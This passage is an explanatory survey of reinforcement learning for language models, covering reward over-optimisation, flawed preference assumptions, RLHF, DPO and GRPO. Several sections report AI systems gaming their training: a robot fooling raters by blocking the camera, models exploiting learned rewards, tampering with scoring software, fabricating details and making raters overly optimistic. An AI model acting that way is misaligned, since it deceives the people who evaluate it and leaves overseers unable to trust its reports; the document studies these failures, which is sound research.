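The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α measures how quickly quality improves at first, and β measures how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/2β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, quality would fall to 1.16, although the reward model's score would be higher. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

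Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

Random error alone would not make quality fall. If the learned reward equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of any gain in predicted reward is a real gain in quality. Quality still improves, but by less than predicted. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers that differ from those in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length after it has stopped helping.

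*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses an example with three possible answers to show how maximising a learned reward can lower the quality of a policy's answers. The original policy gives the first two answers 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward looks informative because it ranks the two common answers correctly, but it gives its highest score to the rare third answer. Average quality falls from 0.74 to 0.4 if the policy maximises the reward completely.

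Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised true quality in Gao and colleagues' experiments. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times didn't. Surprisingly, a larger policy reached its peak true quality at almost the same distance from its starting point as a smaller one.

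Optimising a learned reward does not always make quality rise and then fall. If the learned reward is always exactly 3 too high, it still ranks every answer correctly, and choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set cannot reduce average quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a similar example and cites an analysis in which quality could also improve steadily, decline at once, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the learned reward overrates the behaviour that optimisation selects.

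### More comparisons and repeated rounds

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the qualities of possible answers are independent and normally distributed. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K from the original policy, the greatest achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

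√( min(ln M, K) )

A policy that stays too close to the original wastes information from the comparisons, and one that moves much further than ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, risks over-optimisation. More data therefore justifies more optimisation, but only slowly. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by just 40%.

In experiments over that range, the formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best quality achieved. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better with the smallest reward models and noisy answers. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and used another model's judgements, so the formula still needs testing with trained policies and human raters.

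New comparisons can also come in rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the whole process four times with small language models, each time collecting comparisons of the latest policy's answers. In the first round, true quality eventually fell below its starting point, but by the fourth it stayed above that point even after heavy optimisation. The gains slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. The best approach was to train the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restart the policy from the original model each time. Policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover despite the new comparisons.

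Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found a plateau instead of a collapse. They measured how much of the increase in predicted reward had no matching increase in true quality, as judged by two larger reward models:

unsupported share = 1 − (gain in true quality / gain in predicted reward)

By the end of training, this share was between 41% and 66%. True quality had stopped improving, but it had fallen by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. They attribute this to a penalty on KL divergence from the original policy, which Gao and colleagues had left out of most of their runs.

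A plateau in average quality can hide harmful changes in behaviour. Wang and colleagues built two reward models from different language models, Qwen and Llama. Both were about 80% accurate on new comparisons, but policies trained with them failed in opposite ways. Neither reward model's scores depended on checking facts. The Qwen-based one gave higher scores to answers with confident details, and the Llama-based one to answers with signs of diligence. Policies trained with the Qwen-based model invented details in 97% to 100% of questions about things that do not exist, such as imaginary laws and novels. Those trained with the Llama-based model left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the policy, and usually gave advice on how to look the answer up instead.

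### What the method assumes about people

Fitting a single reward to people's answers assumes that they judge consistently, understand what they see and share one scale of values.

A person's preferences are inconsistent if they prefer answer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is shorter. No reward can represent this cycle. If each preference is equally strong, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts a 50% chance of either answer being preferred in each comparison. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes such cycles to different qualities mattering in different comparisons. Majority votes can also form a cycle even when each voter is consistent. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes preference models that can represent cycles. The agent then has no single score to maximise, but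 it can look for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons, an approach known as Nash learning from human feedback.

Perfectly consistent answers cause a different problem because they show which outcome a person prefers but not by how much. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a choice between rewards of 10 and 11 gets the same answer as one between 10 and 100. In the two rooms, a person who always prefers wiping the table to emptying the bin gives the same answer whether wiping is worth 5 or 2, although that difference can change the best policy when the table is further away. The reward model has to infer the size of the rewards from comparisons with things of intermediate value, or from how often people disagree.

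Raters may also misjudge what they see. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but fooled its raters by putting its hand between the camera and the object. Asking for more comparisons does not fix this, because the same raters will keep approving the trick. Someone who sees the table only through the camera might likewise prefer the tablecloth. *RLHS* (2025) argues that raters often reward an answer for how well they expect it to turn out, so a model can gain by making them too optimistic. It proposes simulating the outcome before asking for the judgement, which produced models that served users' real interests better.

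In 2017, it was fairly safe to assume that raters shared a scale, because they had written instructions on what counted as good play. That assumption is much less safe for questions on which people reasonably disagree. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result of pooling everyone's answers as the reward of a "mythical" user who may not resemble anyone.

Suppose 60% of people value answer A at 0.6 and answer B at 0.5, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. B is better on average, by 0.70 to 0.36. Each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with these values multiplied by a number k that measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. With k = 10, people in the majority often choose B because they only slightly prefer A, so A wins only 44% of comparisons and the reward model correctly ranks B higher. With k = 50, nearly everyone picks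 their favourite, so A wins 60% and the reward model ranks A higher. More reliable raters produce a worse ranking because their choices no longer reflect how strongly they prefer one answer to the other.

Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 2/k of the best possible average value. Nash learning achieves that guarantee. The usual method of fitting one reward and staying close to the original policy can do exponentially worse as k grows. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. Rawat adds that pooling can give raters a reason to answer strategically, since a rater who expects to be outvoted may gain by misreporting a preference.

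## Reinforcement learning on language models

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. It writes by drawing one token from these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. They usually then train it on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning comes after these stages, so it starts from a policy that can already write.

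### Text as a decision process

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) matches each part of a Markov decision process to a part of text generation. The table compares these matches with the two rooms.

| Concept | In the two rooms | In text |
|---|---|---|
| State | the room | the prompt and the tokens written so far |
| Action | "take", "go", "finish" or "back" | the next token |
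| Next state | the room the agent reaches | the same text with the new token at the end |
| Reward | 1 for "take", 5 for "finish" | usually 0 until the answer ends, then one score |
| Discount factor | 0.9 | usually 1 |
| Policy | the probability of each action in each room | the language model |
| Episode | one run through the building | one complete answer |

When a language model generates text without tools, its choice of token determines the next state, so all the randomness comes from the policy. When it uses a search engine, the next state also includes text that the model did not write. *CriticSearch* (2025), which trains a search agent, leaves this text out of the gradient. The environment's terms do not contain the policy's parameters, so they drop out when the policy gradient is derived.

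A discount factor below 1 would make long answers less valuable. With γ = 0.999, a final reward of 1 is worth about 0.37 at the first token of a 1,000-token answer and about 0.14 at the first token of a 2,000-token answer. Yang and colleagues suggest discounting as a simple way to control length, but hardly anyone has tried it. Developers who want shorter answers usually lower the reward for answers that are too long instead.

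### One token or the whole answer

One can also treat the prompt as the only state and the complete answer as a single action. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, which has one decision per episode. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token answer is then one choice among about 10⁴⁷⁰ possibilities, instead of 100 successive choices among 50,000 tokens.

Plain REINFORCE gives the same update whether each token or the whole answer is treated as an action. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over the tokens, and without discounting every token has the same return. The two views differ once an algorithm estimates the value of unfinished answers, as PPO does with its critic. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that these estimates are unnecessary when only complete answers earn a reward.

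The token view is more useful when feedback arrives earlier. Some developers train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, so a proof with a mistake in its third line can lose reward at that line. Yang and colleagues point out that this requires a label for each step, and that automatically derived labels are often worse than human ones.

### The penalty for drifting from a reference model

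A learned reward is reliable only for answers like those people have compared. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically a copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning. For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy π maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence here is the average of ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over the trained policy's answers. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty also keeps the policy from giving the same high-reward answer every time.

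This objective has an exact optimum:

π∗(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, solve the formula for r(x, y) and put the result into the objective. For one prompt, the objective becomes

β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π∗)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π∗.

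Suppose the only two possible answers are "take", with a reward of 1, and "go, finish", with a reward of 4.5, and the reference model chooses "take" 80% of the time. The best policy then chooses "go, finish" 33% of the time with β = 5, 89% with β = 1, and over 99% with β = 0.5. If the reference model instead chooses each answer half the time and β is 1, the best policy chooses "go, finish" 97% of the time. This matches the earlier result with the entropy bonus, because the penalty and the bonus then differ only by a constant. An answer that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of 0, however high its reward.

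For a real language model, Z(x) is a sum over 10⁴⁷⁰ answers, which is too many to add up. PPO and similar methods instead sample answers and take gradient steps towards the optimum.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found a way to use the optimum without computing Z(x). Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln( π∗(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β ln Z(x)

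The Bradley–Terry formula, which predicts people's choices, needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. If y₁ is the answer a person chose and y₂ the one they rejected, the predicted probability of that choice is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−D)), where D = β ln( π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − β ln( π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) )

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the policy to minimise the average of −ln P over a set of recorded comparisons. It uses no separate reward model and generates no new answers during training.

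At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so D is 0 and P is 0.5. Suppose training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, so that the ratio between them grows fourfold. P then rises to 0.8 if β = 1, but only to about 0.53 if β = 0.1. With β = 0.1, the ratio would have to grow about a millionfold for P to reach 0.8. A small β therefore lets the policy move much further from the reference model, as it does in the penalised objective.

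Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. Without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

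One drawback of basic DPO is that it trains on a fixed set of comparisons. If the policy drifts towards kinds of answers that nobody has compared, no new judgements correct it, whereas fresh comparisons corrected such drift in the Atari experiments.

DPO treats the whole answer as one action, but it also has a token-level reading. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that the numbers a language model feeds into its softmax are the optimal action values for some reward, under the penalised objective. For each token, they found that

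β ln( π∗(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the token's reward plus a potential-based shaping term, with the state value as the potential. DPO can therefore assign credit to individual tokens even though people compared only complete answers.

### Why Q-learning is rare here

Developers nearly always train language models with policy gradients, though Q-learning might seem natural if the models' outputs are already action values for some reward. Pretraining supplies probabilities, which a policy gradient can adjust directly. Q-learning would have to turn the same outputs into estimates of expected return for the reward the developers care about, and a token can be likely without leading to a high return.

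The number of actions is another obstacle, because each token in the vocabulary is an action. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) reports that vocabularies often exceed 50,000 tokens, and Llama 3's has 128,000. The Q-learning target uses the highest of the value estimates for all actions, and its upward bias grows with the number of actions. The bias was 1.54 standard deviations in the earlier example with ten equally good actions, and it is about 4.2 with 50,000.

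Bootstrapping then has to carry a single reward back through thousands of tokens. Results with PPO are indirect evidence that this works badly, because a lower λ in generalised advantage estimation means relying more on the critic. When Ahmadian and colleagues trained language models on human preferences, reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1 to 0. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a similar result on mathematics problems, where PPO did considerably worse with λ = 0.95 than with λ = 1. At 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has a direct weight of only 0.6%, and the critic has to supply the rest. The report adds that a model reasoning at length often revises what it wrote earlier, which makes the final score hard to predict from an unfinished answer.

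Researchers have nevertheless built value-based methods for text, which Yang and colleagues sort into two groups. Methods in the first group, including Q-SFT, TBRM and ShiQ, train the language model itself on a value-learning objective. TBRM computes one temporal-difference error for the whole answer, and ShiQ includes several real rewards before it bootstraps. Methods in the second group, including Q♯ and ILQL, leave the language model frozen and train a separate value network, whose estimates are used to raise or lower each token's probability during generation. Reported advantages include learning from fewer samples, greater stability and, for some methods, proofs of convergence. Even so, in June 2026 Yang and colleagues still listed value-based training of language models as largely unexplored.

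### Doing without a critic

PPO's critic also uses a lot of memory. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it is typically as large as the policy. Ahmadian and colleagues note that PPO can require up to four large networks in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the critic and the reward model.

A language model can answer the same prompt many times, which provides a baseline without a critic. ReMax uses the reward of the answer the model gives when it always picks the likeliest token. REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO, compares each answer with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gives answer i the advantage

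Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four answers to a mathematics problem get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both ½, so GRPO's advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. RLOO's would be +⅔, −⅔, −⅔ and +⅔. Apart from a constant factor, the methods differ only in that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives rare outcomes more weight. If only one of the four answers is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58.

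If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a small constant that stabilises the division when the standard deviation is close to 0.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, including the tokens of a mistake that the model later corrected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more answers per prompt than they use with other methods, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the other answers in its group. The rest of the algorithm resembles PPO and uses the same clipped objective.

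GRPO normally subtracts the reference-model penalty directly from the objective, while PPO subtracts it from the reward at each token. DeepSeek's researchers think PPO's version may discourage long answers, because the penalties add up over the tokens. Some papers drop the penalty altogether, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does for mathematical reasoning with tools.

### Simple methods against PPO

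Ahmadian and colleagues tested how much of PPO is necessary for training a language model. They trained Pythia and Llama models, each with about 7 billion parameters, to write summaries or to hold helpful and harmless conversations. They then used GPT-4 to measure how often each method's answers beat a reference answer.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
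| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE with average past reward as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

The paper attributes the result to starting from a pretrained model, which puts almost all its probability on a few tokens at each step. This makes the gradient much less noisy than the size of the vocabulary suggests. Clipping affected less than 5% of the terms in a batch on average, and removing it did no harm.

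The size of PPO's deficit is harder to trust, because its settings may have been poor. With Llama, its dialogue answers averaged about 17 tokens, against 61 for RLOO. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning. This supports the more modest conclusion that simple methods can match PPO with fewer computing resources and fewer settings to get wrong.

Clipping can still matter, and DeepSeek's researchers call the clip range crucial in their training. They set it to 10 instead of the usual 0.2 because a low value removed the gradient for many tokens and made the model worse. Too high a value, however, could cause instability.

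### When the model never finds the answer

With rewards of 0 and 1, the model can learn to get a problem right only if at least one answer in a group is right. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers contains a success about 15% of the time. At 0.01%, about one group in 600 does. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested this with versions of Qwen3-8B. One began with a 42.8% chance of producing the target text and could learn from its successes. Two others began at 0% and never produced the target during training.

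According to *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), researchers still debate how much reinforcement learning adds to a model's abilities and how much it brings out what the model learned in pretraining.

Even a good starting model can become less likely to give its best answers during training. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10% and rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. The average reward is 0.82. With a softmax policy, the gradient for each answer's preference is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018 for the best answer and 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064 for the common one. The common answer's preference rises so much more that the best answer's probability falls, while the average reward rises.

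*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* calls this coverage collapse and proves that it can be severe. In its example, the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six, yet REINFORCE can take exponentially many steps to approach the best reward. Exact gradients do not prevent this. Neither does a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because a penalty weak enough to allow the final improvement is too weak to stop the collapse.

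The remedy it analyses is to use a strong penalty and repeatedly replace the reference model with the latest policy. If each round is solved exactly, it multiplies the probabilities by another exp(r/β) before rescaling, so ten rounds with β = 5 end at the same policy as one round with β = 0.5. Each round requires only a small, easy change to the policy. DeepSeek was already doing something similar in 2025, replacing the reference model every 400 steps.

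### People, AI judges and automatic checks

InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2022, was the first language model trained with PPO at large scale, according to Yang and colleagues. OpenAI first fine-tuned a pretrained model on example answers, then trained a reward model on human preferences between answers, and finally used PPO to raise the predicted reward. These three stages became the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

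Human judgements are slow and expensive, so developers also use AI judges. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. AI judges have biases, such as favouring longer answers or whichever answer comes first. To train one of its reward models, DeepSeek had an earlier model compare each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order. It kept only the pairs with a clear difference and balanced the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, which produced 66,000 comparisons.

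Some rewards can be computed automatically, without relying on opinion. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run submitted code on a set of tests. Researchers call these verifiable rewards. DeepSeek-R1 made them central to training models that reason at length.

DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without any supervised fine-tuning. The model received reward for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but it was not told how to reason. Training ran for 10,400 steps of GRPO, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer as it began to check its work and try other approaches.

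DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for these problems because it had seen models exploit them in long training runs. But checks for correctness did not make the reasoning easy to read, and R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added supervised fine-tuning, a reward for keeping to one language, and learned rewards for helpfulness and safety. The language reward slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek used the learned rewards for general questions only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

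In that final stage, R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of general answers, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. Its score on AIME rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%, because earlier stages had already trained its mathematical reasoning extensively.

Checks have limits too. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it was hard to tell whether they were correct, and it had no reliable check for writing. A test suite is still a proxy for a working program, as the cases of models tampering with their scoring software show.

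Developers now commonly combine these sources. Srivastava and Aggarwal describe human feedback as the dominant way to make models follow people's wishes, and verifiable rewards as a major source of better step-by-step reasoning. Yang and colleagues report that PPO and GRPO dominate current training, but that most recent pipelines also train specialist teacher models, which then give a student model detailed feedback on its own answers. In November 2026, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* found little consensus among developers of leading open models, even on which objective to optimise.

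### Does preference training count as reinforcement learning?

Some researchers see preference training as much simpler than the problems reinforcement learning was designed for. The model gets one reward per answer, and the environment only appends the chosen token. Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that the whole process reduces to a bandit problem. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues presented DPO as a way of "avoiding reinforcement learning".

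RLHF can still be counted as reinforcement learning when it is treated as a bandit problem, because a bandit problem is a Markov decision process with episodes one step long. A model trained with PPO or RLOO also generates its own training data, and its reward does not show what a better answer would have been. Both features distinguish reinforcement learning from supervised learning. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues place RLHF at "an unusual intersection between contextual bandits and RL", and they show that even DPO can be derived as a form of Q-learning that satisfies a Bellman equation.

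The case for calling RLHF reinforcement learning is strong when the model generates new answers during training. The case is weaker for DPO on a fixed set of comparisons, because this method involves no trial and error, although it has the same optimum as RLHF. The bandit view stops fitting once a model searches the web or runs programs, because the model must then choose later actions after seeing results it could not fully predict.
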